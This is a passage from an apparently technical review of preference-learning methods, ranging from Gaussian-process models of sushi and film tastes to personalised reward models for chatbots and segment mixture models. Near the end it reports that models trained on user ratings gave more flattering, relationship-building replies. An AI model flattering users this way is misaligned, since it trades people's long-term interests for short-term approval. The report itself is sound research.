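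Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on a survey in which 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten types of sushi. They trained it on only 50 people and measured how far the recommended sushi fell short of each test user's favourite. It did better at every stage than two existing methods that didn't use other people's answers. Those methods also differed from it in how they modelled utility or chose questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of pooling.

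In a second test, the method worked better with learned length-scales than with default ones. This doesn't show whether characteristics such as age and region helped either, because the program had also learned the length-scales for the sushi and the amount of noise in people's answers.

### Turning comparisons into a yes-or-no problem

In *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (2012), Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues simplified the mathematics by modelling differences in utility directly. They defined g(a, b) = f(a) − f(b), where f is a person's utility function, so g is positive when the person prefers a to b. If f follows a Gaussian process, so does g, because the difference between jointly Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian.

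The kernel for g follows from expanding the covariance of two differences, in the same way as multiplying out (a − b)(c − d):

covariance of g(a, b) and g(c, d) = κ(a, c) + κ(b, d) − κ(a, d) − κ(b, c)

Houlsby and colleagues call this the preference kernel. It measures how similar two comparisons are, whereas an ordinary kernel measures how similar two options are. With the temperature kernel above, the comparison of 19 with 15 degrees and the comparison of 20 with 16 have a covariance of 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.61 − 0.25 = 1.04. Each has a variance of 1.18, so their correlation is 0.88. If Alice prefers 19 degrees to 15, she probably also prefers 20 to 16. Swapping the two options in one of the comparisons reverses the sign of the covariance.

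The probability that the person chooses a is Φ(g(a, b)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. Predicting a preference then becomes a yes-or-no classification problem, for which efficient methods already existed.

The preference kernel allows only functions that are a difference between two utilities, so it rules out circular preferences, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe an alternative kernel that permits such cycles.

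### Shared functions with personal weights

Houlsby and colleagues then built every user's function from a small number D of shared functions:

g_u(a, b) = w_u1 h₁(a, b) + w_u2 h₂(a, b) + … + w_uD h_D(a, b)

All users share the functions h₁ to h_D, which have Gaussian process priors with the preference kernel, but each user u has their own weights w. Nobody specifies in advance what the shared functions represent, so the program estimates them and the weights together from people's answers. It repeatedly improves a Gaussian approximation to each unknown.

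Suppose that one shared function favours fatty sushi and another favours unusual sushi, and that their values for fatty tuna against a cucumber roll are 0.8 and −0.5. A user with weights of 2 and 0 has a utility difference of 1.6 and chooses the tuna with a probability of about 95%. A user with weights of −1 and 1 has a difference of −1.3 and chooses the tuna with a probability of about 10%. The second user's negative weight turns a liking for fatty sushi into a dislike, so both users' answers help the program learn the same function.

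This model is closely related to the kernel over people and options. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the general result that when outputs are weighted sums of independent Gaussian processes with the same kernel, the covariance between two outputs is that kernel multiplied by a similarity score. The score for two users is the product of their weights on each shared function, summed over all the shared functions. For the two sushi eaters it is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2, so evidence that one likes something is evidence that the other dislikes it.

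The program therefore learns how similar people are from their answers instead of their characteristics. The kernel that Bonilla and colleagues used for people is an exponential, so the similarities it produces are always positive. At most, it can treat two people with opposite tastes as unrelated.

Houlsby and colleagues also made a version that uses people's characteristics. It gives each weight a Gaussian process prior over users, so people with similar characteristics start out with similar weights.

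### How the methods compare

Houlsby and colleagues tested all these approaches on five data sets with 100 users each. They trained each method on 30 comparisons per user in the simulated data, 15 in the Jura data and 20 in the others, and repeated each test 25 times. The table gives the percentage of held-back comparisons that each method predicted wrongly.

| Data set | Separate models | Common prior | Shared functions | Shared functions with user characteristics | Kernel over people and options |
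|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 18.7 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 26.6 |
| MovieLens (films) | 21.7 | 16.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| Election | 30.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 19.9 | 40.1 |
| Jura | 18.1 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| Simulated users | 22.6 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The common prior and the shared functions both beat separate models on every data set, but only Sushi and MovieLens contain individual people's preferences. The better of the two methods made 14% fewer errors on Sushi and 24% fewer on MovieLens. The largest gain, on the Election data, is weak evidence about personal tastes, because Houlsby and colleagues built that data set from the votes for each party in the 2010 British general election. The Jura data record concentrations of heavy metals in a region of Switzerland.

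The common prior and the shared functions were about equally accurate except on the Election data, where the common prior made far fewer errors. One likely reason is that the common prior includes a mean, which represents the typical user. Houlsby and colleagues' prior centres every weight on zero, so before a user answers anything, the model gives every option the same chance of being preferred, even if almost all other users prefer the same one.

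### Why users' characteristics made predictions worse

Adding users' characteristics to the shared functions increased the error on all four real data sets. The kernel over people and options did even worse, making more errors than separate models. But it was the most accurate method on the simulated data, where preferences did depend on users' characteristics. It therefore works when users with similar characteristics have similar preferences, and Houlsby and colleagues conclude that this did not seem to be true in the real data.

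A false assumption does so much damage because the utility f(t, x) depends on a person only through their characteristics t. Two people with the same age, gender and region therefore have the same utility function. If they disagree, the model treats the disagreement as noise, however many questions they answer. In effect, it pools data completely across people with the same recorded characteristics and partially across people with similar ones.

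Bonilla and colleagues had reported good results with the same method on the same sushi survey. The two findings are compatible, because they compared it only with methods that ignored other users and also differed from it in other ways. Houlsby and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods so that all of them used the preference kernel and the same type of approximation. This makes their comparison fairer, although the original programs might have given somewhat different results.

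Bonilla and colleagues thought that similarities between users might be informative, because the documentation for the sushi data describes a strong link between food preferences and region. Even if average tastes differ between regions, region predicts an individual's tastes poorly when people within each region differ much more than the regional averages do. The credit-card survey in the last section showed the same pattern for men and women. Characteristics that directly affect a choice can be more useful, as car ownership probably was for predicting trips in London.

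### Choosing the next question

Some questions reveal much more about a person than others. Houlsby and colleagues choose the comparison with the highest expected information, using a method they call Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). For each possible comparison, the program calculates

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if g were known

It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50/50 answer and 0 for a certain one. The first term is high whenever the program's prediction is uncertain. The second is high when the person is close to indifferent, so that their answer would be unpredictable even if their preferences were known perfectly.

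Suppose the program's prediction for each of two questions is 50/50. For the first, the person is known to be indifferent, so both terms are 1 bit and the answer would provide no information. For the second, g is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so the person has a strong preference in an unknown direction. Given the correct value of g, the program could predict the answer with 98% confidence, leaving only 0.16 bits of uncertainty. The second question is therefore worth 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 bits, and the program selects it.

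BALD needs only the current posterior. Directly calculating how much each possible answer would narrow the posterior requires computing a new one for each of the two answers to every possible comparison.

A larger test used up to 1,000 users per data set. For the sushi and film data, the program started with five comparisons from each person and then added ten more. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions after all fifteen comparisons.

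| Method | Sushi | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, random questions | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Separate models, questions chosen by BALD | 17.9 | 22.5 |
| Shared functions, random questions | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Shared functions, questions chosen by BALD | 14.4 | 16.3 |

On the sushi data, choosing good questions helped about as much as sharing preference functions between users, and doing both gave almost exactly the sum of the two gains. On the film data, sharing helped more. A simpler rule, which asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, came within a percentage point of BALD on both data sets when combined with shared functions.

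Bonilla and colleagues' program instead estimates how much the answer to each question would improve its final recommendation, and asks the question with the largest expected improvement. Asking someone to compare two kinds of sushi they almost certainly dislike would do little to improve the recommendation, but BALD may still ask this question if the answer would reveal something about the person's general tastes. Bonilla and colleagues' method suits finding one good option, while BALD suits predicting many different choices.

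### From a hundred users to thousands

An exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. The kernel over people and options is the slowest method because it puts everyone's comparisons into a single Gaussian process. With 100 users, it took 215 seconds to train on the sushi data. The common prior needs one smaller Gaussian process per person and took 20 seconds. Houlsby and colleagues' model needs one per shared function and took 4 seconds with 20 functions for the 100 people. Separate models took less than a second.

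Using too many shared functions did little harm. Houlsby and colleagues simulated data from five functions, and their model still predicted well when it used 20, because the estimation method tends to shrink unnecessary functions towards zero.

A Gaussian process model that stores values for every user and every comparison eventually runs out of memory as the data grow. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) removes this limit in two ways. Its method estimates utilities only at a fixed number of representative points, found by grouping similar options, and uses the kernel to estimate the rest. It also updates its estimates from small random batches of comparisons. The time and memory for each step therefore depend on the number of representative points and the batch size, not on the size of the whole data set.

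They also changed the model. Their shared functions give utilities to single options instead of pairs, so the program can rank options that nobody has compared. And they added a consensus function t(x), which is the same for everyone:

utility of x to user u = t(x) + w_u1 v₁(x) + … + w_uC v_C(x)

The consensus acts like the population mean in a hierarchical prior. A user who has answered nothing gets a prediction close to the consensus, and the weighted functions v₁ to v_C describe how users differ from it.

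Simpson and Gurevych tested the model on three versions of the sushi data. The table gives the percentage of held-back comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 25 repeats. Results typically varied by up to 2 points across repeats.

| Method | 100 people, 10 types, 5 comparisons each | 100 people, 10 types, 20 comparisons each | 5,000 people, 100 types, 10 comparisons each |
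|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Separate models | 67 | 83 | 75 |
| Consensus and shared functions | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| Consensus and shared functions, with user characteristics | 71 | 84 | 76 |

Complete pooling stayed at 65% because more answers can't help a model that gives everyone the same preferences. Separate models improved quickly. Ten types of sushi make only 45 pairs, so 20 answers cover almost half of them, and other people's answers can add little. With 5,000 people and 100 types, shared functions predicted more comparisons correctly than separate models but were no better at ranking the options. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.57 with people's true rankings, compared with 0.60 for separate models.

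Using characteristics such as age group, gender and region again tended to reduce accuracy. It may have helped slightly when each person had answered only five questions, but the difference was within the variation between repeats.

The newer method took about 30 minutes on the largest version of the data, using a 12-core computer. Houlsby and colleagues' model took about as long, so the newer method's main advantage at this size was lower memory use. Using representative points instead of all the options did not reduce accuracy on the two smaller versions.

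Simpson and Gurevych also used data from 1,442 crowd workers who judged which of two arguments was more convincing, with arguments drawn from both sides of 16 online debates. Each test used about 16,400 comparisons for training, or 11 per worker, and measured accuracy on one side of one debate, whose arguments were excluded from training. Modelling the workers individually raised accuracy from 71% to 72%, although the predicted probabilities became slightly less reliable. Among workers with more than 50 training comparisons, accuracy rose from 72% to 74%. Without the consensus function, accuracy across all workers fell to 68%, below the 71% achieved by ignoring individual differences. When people have answered few questions, estimating what most people think can matter more than modelling in detail how they differ.

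### Gaussian processes for many users today

Recent uses of these methods are mostly in the design of devices and interfaces, where each answer takes some effort and a few parameters, such as brightness and contrast, describe each option. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists two common ways to help a new user. A program can merge all earlier users' data into one model, often a multi-task Gaussian process, or keep a separate model for each earlier user and combine the models' predictions.

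In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, Li, Liao and Holz (2025) kept a separate model for each user because they were concerned that one shared model would hide real differences between people. Their program helps people adjust the look of a photo. In each round, a new user picks their favourite from a gallery of versions, and the program uses the choice to update that user's Gaussian process. It then checks how often each earlier user's model agrees with the new user's model about the versions compared so far, and gives the models that agree most the most influence on what it shows next.

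In Li and colleagues' method, other users' influence fades to zero over a set number of rounds, after which only the new user's own choices count. A hierarchical prior also loses influence as answers accumulate, but at a rate that depends on the data. The fixed schedule is simpler to control, but somebody has to choose it in advance.

Participants who wanted a particular look, such as "warm", needed an average of 5.9 rounds when the program could use data from earlier users who had worked on the same look, compared with 9.5 rounds without earlier data. Data from earlier users who had worked on different looks reduced the average to 7.4 rounds. In a second application, lighting a virtual-reality scene, the average fell from 6.9 to 4.1 rounds.

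*Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2025) points out that when a system keeps every earlier user's model, the time needed to adapt to each new user grows in proportion to the number of stored models. Shared functions avoid this because a new user needs only a new set of weights.

Some researchers still fit a separate Gaussian process to each person. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) does this for people wearing a powered exoskeleton, and gets more information from each wearer instead of using data from others. Wearers compare pairs of settings and also rate single settings as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. If a wearer rates one setting acceptable and another unacceptable in the same situation, the two ratings count as an extra comparison, with no further trials needed.

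## How do reward models for language models share information between users?

Most personalised reward models for chatbots, including the reward-features model of Barreto and colleagues, use a few shared functions that each user weights differently, as Houlsby and colleagues' Gaussian process model does. Instead of a kernel, they use a pretrained neural network that turns a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers called features. They differ from one another mainly in what they assume about a user who has given only a few answers.

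### The shared reward basis in LoRe

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write user u's reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = w_u · A e(x, y)

The list e(x, y) holds 4,096 features from an existing reward model, which stays fixed. The matrix A combines these features into B basis rewards, and w_u holds the user's B weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose one basis reward favours detail and another favours brevity. A long reply scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and a short reply scores 0.5 and 1. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the long reply gets a total reward of 1.6 and the short one gets 0.6, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a 73% chance that this user picks the long reply. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the chance is 38%.

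The program learns A and the training users' weights together, by minimising

sum over users of the average of log(1 + exp(−[r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected)]))

The training loss averages over each user's comparisons before adding up the users, so a person with 200 comparisons counts no more than a person with five. For a new user, the program keeps A fixed and minimises the same loss over the weights alone. With five basis rewards, it fits four free numbers instead of the 4,096 in a separate model for that user.

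The matrix A partly replaces a hierarchical prior because, like the covariance matrix in the credit-card survey, it lets an answer about one reply change the predictions for many others. But LoRe has no counterpart to the prior's mean, so nothing pulls a newcomer's weights towards a typical user's. After a single answer, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the basis reward that most favours the chosen reply. In the example, one vote for the long reply would make the newcomer appear to care only about detail, unless the program stopped optimising early. LoRe therefore combines complete pooling for the basis with no pooling for the weights.

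### Real and simulated users

Two data sets supply most of the real preferences in this research. One of them, PRISM, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was collected. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then wrote their own prompts, rated replies from up to four language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, which researchers turn into comparisons. The sample is diverse, but white, Western and English-speaking people are overrepresented.

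Participants chose their own topics, so two people seldom judged the same replies. Kirk and colleagues point out that even a model trained on everyone's pooled judgments can therefore adapt to users indirectly, by learning what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

Community Alignment is larger, with about 15,000 participants in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, argues that standard ways of collecting comparisons make some preferences impossible to learn. The data set is meant to help models represent a wider range of preferences, although the paper does not recommend that a chatbot follow every one of them.

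Many experiments use simulated users instead. The PersonalLLM data set has 10,402 prompts, each with eight replies scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's reward is a random weighted average of those ten scores. The user always prefers the reply with the highest reward to the one with the lowest, so their choices are never inconsistent. In the most diverse version, almost every user follows just one of the ten models. These users fit LoRe's assumptions perfectly, because their rewards are weighted sums of a few shared functions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

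### LoRe's results and a formatting error

Given nine comparisons from each of 1,000 new simulated users, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of their other choices, compared with 86.4% for one reward model trained on everybody. Bose and colleagues also used 40 annotators from TL;DR, a data set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They learned the basis from 20 annotators and treated the other 20 as new users with 50 comparisons each. When each training user supplied 100 comparisons, LoRe's accuracy was 66.2% and the single model's was 60.0%. With 150, the figures were 66.7% and 64.3%, so LoRe's advantage shrank as the single model got more data.

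LoRe reported its largest gain on PRISM, from 61.0% to 71.0%, for the 643 new users, although each had supplied fewer than four comparisons. An error in the code helped to produce this result. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the released program passed preferred replies to the neural network as plain text but rejected replies as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could use this punctuation to tell the two apart. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the program with the error, it scored about 98% on held-out comparisons. After they fixed the error, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as the pretrained reward model without personalisation. LoRe's developers told them privately that the error had affected the published figures.

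### Keeping track of uncertainty about the user

LoRe gives every user one best estimate, whether it rests on three answers or three hundred. An earlier method keeps a probability distribution over each user's preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a user by a short list of unobserved numbers, z. A network called an encoder reads several of the user's comparisons and outputs a bell curve q(z) as an approximate posterior. The reward model then takes z as an extra input alongside the reply. Training maximises

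average over q(z) of log P(the user's choices | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes movement of the posterior away from the prior p(z), which produces shrinkage. Suppose z is a single number and the prior is a standard bell curve. Moving the posterior to a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3 units. Raising the predicted probability of an answer from 50% to 90% gains 0.59 units, so the gain outweighs the penalty only if the move improves the predictions of at least four answers by that much.

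Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on constructed users because they found no public data sets with clearly conflicting preferences. In one test, one type of user always chose the more helpful reply and the other always chose the more honest one. They removed the comparisons on which the two types agreed, so a single reward model could do little better than guess, and it scored 49.8%. Variational preference learning scored 74.8% after seeing two to eight answers. With four types, the single model scored 53.5% and variational preference learning scored 61.5%. The types were the same in training and testing, so the encoder only had to identify which known type a user belonged to.

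### Variational reward factorization

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines an encoder with LoRe's shared basis. Its method, VRF, finds a user's weights in three steps:

1. The encoder turns each comparison i into a bell curve with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², which describes where the user might lie in a space of preferences.
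2. The program merges these curves, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The merged variance is σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1/σ_i²), and the merged mean is μ_u = σ_u² Σ(μ_i/σ_i²).
3. Each basis reward k also has a bell curve in this space. The user's weight on it is proportional to exp(−d_k/τ), where d_k is the squared distance between the user's curve and the basis reward's curve, and τ is a constant. The distance counts differences in both mean and spread.

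If one comparison gives an estimate of 1 for the position, with a variance of 1, and another gives an estimate of 3, with a variance of 0.25, the merged estimate has a mean of 2.6 and a variance of 0.2.

The prior is an equal mixture of the basis rewards' bell curves, which the program learns from all the training users. Because it has several centres, it can draw a user towards the nearest common style of preference. A prior with a single mean would draw everyone towards the middle, as happened to the 10% minority in the earlier example. The merging formula has no term for the prior, so the prior influences new users only through the encoder, which training penalises for placing people far from the prior.

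VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the basis rewards disagree. If m is the weighted average of their differences between two replies, and v is the weighted variance of those differences, the probability of choosing the first reply is

logistic(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Suppose a user puts equal weight on two basis rewards. One scores the first reply higher by 4, and the other scores the second reply higher by 2. The mean difference m is then 1, and the variance v is 9. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% probability that the user prefers the first reply, while VRF gives 62%.

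The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over five runs. PAL, another published method, describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype users. The simulated users come from the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, and the TL;DR column uses 150 comparisons per training user.

| Method | Simulated users | TL;DR annotators | PRISM participants |
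|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

VRF beat the single model by 4.6 percentage points on the simulated users, 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. The gain on PRISM is somewhat larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.9 points for the single model and 0.5 for VRF. LoRe was slightly less accurate than the single model on PRISM, which agrees with what Eldagla and colleagues found after correcting the code. Variational preference learning was worse than the single model on all three data sets.

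The choice of prior clearly affected accuracy for the simulated users. Replacing the learned mixture with a standard bell curve lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 91.4%. Removing the penalty altogether lowered it only to 93.5%, so a badly fitting prior was worse than none. On PRISM, the same two changes gave 60.3% and 60.8%, which are too close to tell apart.

VRF improved the predicted probabilities on PRISM more than the accuracy. Across training and new users, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Some of this improvement may come from making less confident predictions in general, which requires no knowledge of the individual user.

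### Fixed priors over reward weights

A Bayesian model of one user need not learn anything from other users' answers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, start with a list of known reward functions, such as standard measures of the quality of a summary. They train one version of a language model to score highly on each. To serve a particular user, they average the parameters of these versions in proportion to the user's reward weights, w, which they estimate from comparisons:

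posterior(w, τ) ∝ Π logistic(z_i w · d_i / τ) × Dirichlet(w) × p(τ)

In this formula, d_i is the scaled difference between two replies' rewards, and z_i is +1 or −1 depending on which reply the user chose. The temperature τ measures how noisy the answers are. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and this one gives every reward the same expected weight.

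With two rewards, a flat prior over their weights and a temperature of 2 (the centre of the study's prior for temperature), one answer that fully favours the first reward raises its expected weight from 0.50 to 0.54. Ten such answers in a row raise it to 0.79. The flat prior pulls each user's estimate towards equal weights, not towards the majority's tastes, so it doesn't distort estimates for people with unusual tastes in the majority's favour. But data from others who share those tastes doesn't improve the estimates either. Users share only the reward functions and the trained models.

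Shen and colleagues tested the method with language models playing six or seven personas per task. After 100 comparisons, the personas preferred their personalised model to an equal mixture in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. These are win rates for generated text, so they aren't comparable to the accuracies in the previous table.

The prior made the weights more stable but did not improve the text. With 100 or fewer comparisons, the estimated weights varied less from sample to sample than maximum-likelihood estimates, which use no prior. But the personas preferred the maximum-likelihood models on all three tasks, choosing the Bayesian version in 28% of decided cases for summaries, 45% for captions and 43% for stories. One likely reason is that the prior pulls everyone towards the equal mixture, which the personas disliked. Each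 task also has 16 to 29 rewards, and after 10 or 25 comparisons the plausible ranges for the weights were about as wide as before any comparisons.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) also use a fixed prior in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model takes a few example comparisons as input along with the replies it scores, and a uniform prior pulls its prediction towards 50%. With the prior at full strength, training moves the predicted probability for the preferred reply towards 67% after one example and 94% after sixteen.

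### Learning the prior from complete profiles

If a designer knows some people's preferences in full, the prior can include correlations between preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CAPE. Each user's preferences are ratings on criteria such as humour, formal definitions or worked examples. Each task has 15 criteria, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. CAPE learns the correlations from complete profiles, then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of a new user's preferences after each answer.

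In one example, the next question is about formal definitions if the user rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user likes it. CAPE can also predict preferences that its questions didn't cover.

The study scored replies on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply written with full knowledge of the user's profile. After asking five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8 across four kinds of tasks. Replies based on the average user's preferences, which required no questions, scored 75.5. Users' own answers added 4 to 6 points on each task, so most of the improvement over a generic reply came from knowing the population's preferences. When the researchers removed the correlations between criteria, extra questions hardly improved on the population average. Choosing the most informative questions instead of random ones saved about one question per user.

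All the users in this study were simulated, and their preferences had the same structure throughout. Bose, Li and colleagues note that real users may give noisy or inconsistent answers, or change their minds.

### Separating what people share from how they differ

LoRe's weights mix preferences common to everyone with those of the individual. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two by writing each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation:

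w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The shared part works like the consensus function in Simpson and Gurevych's model. The weights can be negative, so two users can have opposite views of the same basis reward. In a test with simulated users and only one basis reward, this version predicted 89% of choices correctly. LoRe predicted 51% correctly because, with one basis reward, it gives everyone the same reward function. It needed a second basis reward to reach similar accuracy.

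Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus two penalties, one on the size of the shared reward and one on the size of the personal deviations:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²)

V is the matrix of basis rewards. The penalty on deviations has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on the population's reward function. A very large penalty strength λ_δ gives complete pooling, while a value of zero lets each person's weights fit that person's answers freely.

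Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to 200 Community Alignment participants with a median of 225 comparisons each. It was 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, while LoRe was 3 points less accurate than the pretrained model. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, which suggests it had memorised individual answers. All of the method's gain came from the part shared between users. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and the same was true for participants with at least 200 comparisons.

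In a separate test, the researchers trained the shared part on data from 140 participants and adapted it to 60 newcomers. The pretrained reward model predicted 63.8% of the newcomers' choices.

| Comparisons from each newcomer | Shared part only (% correct) | With a personal deviation (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

On PRISM, a participant's own reward function predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen participant's did. To check that the method could find differences between users, the researchers altered the PRISM features so that half the users liked a certain property and half disliked it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The original data therefore probably contain no difference this strong and simple, but they could contain weaker ones or ones that these features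 do not capture.

The researchers could describe the shared part but not the personal ones, which were almost identical to it. In Community Alignment, the shared reward function favoured confident, helpful, fluent, diverse and well-formatted replies more than the pretrained reward model did. Reply length did not explain people's choices. These descriptions are tentative because the links to these properties were weak and depended on which language model had written the examples that defined each property. For repetition, examples from two language models defined opposite directions.

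A shared part learned from one population may not suit another. The function learned from PRISM correctly predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model and 70.5% for the function learned from Community Alignment itself.

### Why simulated users make the gains look larger

VRF reduced errors proportionally much more for simulated users than for real ones. Compared with a single reward model, it cut the error rate for new simulated users by about half, from 9.5% to 4.9%, but for PRISM participants only from 39.8% to 38.4%. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, a simulated user's own reward function beat another user's by 40 percentage points, while the difference for real people was approximately zero.

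The way researchers build simulated users explains much of this. Researchers usually give these users strong, opposing tastes that match the form of the model, and often leave out comparisons where the users agree or have no clear preference. Real people agree on many replies, and some of their choices are too inconsistent for any model to predict. The gains also depend on how much the simulated users differ. VRF's advantage over a single model fell from 4.6 points in the most diverse version of PersonalLLM to 1.8 in the most uniform one.

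Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation on real people by inviting PRISM participants back two years later. The 530 who returned talked to four language models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. Another also learned a personal code for each participant, a weighted sum of shared components much like a reward basis. A third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth had no PRISM data.

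Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personal code added only a marginal gain over pooled training. Responses from both trained models also contained more flattery and more attempts to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward such behaviour in short tests even though it may harm them in the long run.

In a repeat of the experiment, GPT-4o played each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in broadly the same order as the real participants did. But they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated judgements did. They also raised different topics and were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen. Simulations like these can help compare models on average, but they are a poor test of whether a model has learned what a particular person wants.

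## How does dividing people into segments work?

A segment model replaces the continuous range of tastes in a hierarchical prior with a small set of K segments. Each person belongs to one segment, and all members of a segment share one utility function. This resembles a shared reward basis in which each user puts all their weight on a single function. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar, 2017) describes this finite mixture model as widely used in marketing, where it dates back at least to 1989.

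The unknowns are the segments' utility functions, u₁ to u_K, and the share of people in each segment, π₁ to π_K. Nobody records which segment a person belongs to, so the probability of their answers is an average over the possibilities:

P(answers) = π₁ P(answers | u₁) + … + π_K P(answers | u_K)

Each term covers all of a person's answers together, because people stay in the same segment from one question to the next. This lets the model separate lasting differences from noise.

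### Fitting a finite mixture model

The usual fitting method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Birlutiu and colleagues also used to learn their common prior. For segments, it works as follows:

1. Guess each segment's preferences and share.
2. Work out the probability that each person belongs to each segment. This is proportional to the segment's share multiplied by the probability that a member would give that person's answers.
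3. Refit each segment's preferences to everyone's answers, weighting each person by their probability of membership. A segment's new share is the average of these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose four people each compare A with B ten times and choose A 8, 7, 6 and 2 times. The program's initial guesses are that the two segments are equally large, and that members choose A 60% of the time in segment 1 and 40% of the time in segment 2. The person who chose A six times is the hardest to assign to a segment.

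| Round | Probability that the third person is in segment 1 | Segment 1 chooses A | Segment 2 chooses A | Share in segment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 37% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 29% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% | 21% | 75% |

As the segments move apart, the memberships become clearer, which moves the segments further apart. The program settles at about 70% and 20%, with three people in one segment and one in the other. With real options, a segment's preferences are a utility function instead of a percentage, so step 3 fits a weighted Bradley–Terry model.

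The result depends on the starting guess. If both segments start with the same preferences, every person fits both equally well and the program never separates the segments. Zhou and Brunskill (2016) point out in *Latent Contextual Bandits and their Application to Personalized Recommendations for New Users* that EM can also stop at a solution that is not the best one. It is therefore sensible to run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit.

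### Firm and probabilistic membership

A simpler version puts each person entirely in the segment that fits them best. In the example, it finishes after one round and produces the same two groups. It works well when people have given enough answers to show which segment they belong to.

When each person gives only a few answers, firm assignment exaggerates the differences between segments. In the population from the earlier section on shrinkage, 90% of people have a taste weight of +2/3 and 10% have a weight of −1. If option A has one unit more of the attribute than option B, people in the first group choose A with probability 0.66 and people in the second with probability 0.27. When everyone answers once, 62% choose A. Firm assignment can fit these answers perfectly with one segment that always chooses A and another that always chooses B, although no such people exist. Probabilistic membership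 doesn't have to produce such extreme segments, but it can't find the true ones from single answers either, because many different mixtures predict the same 62%.

More answers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the program is given the true segments and assigns 1,000 people from this population to them after 16 answers each. It would put about 11 of the 100 minority members in the majority's segment and about 16 of the 900 majority members in the minority's. The minority's segment would have about 105 people, including about 16 who don't share its preferences. Refitting the segment to all of their answers would pull its estimated preferences towards the majority's. Probabilistic membership limits this effect by giving doubtful cases less weight.

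### Segments fixed in advance

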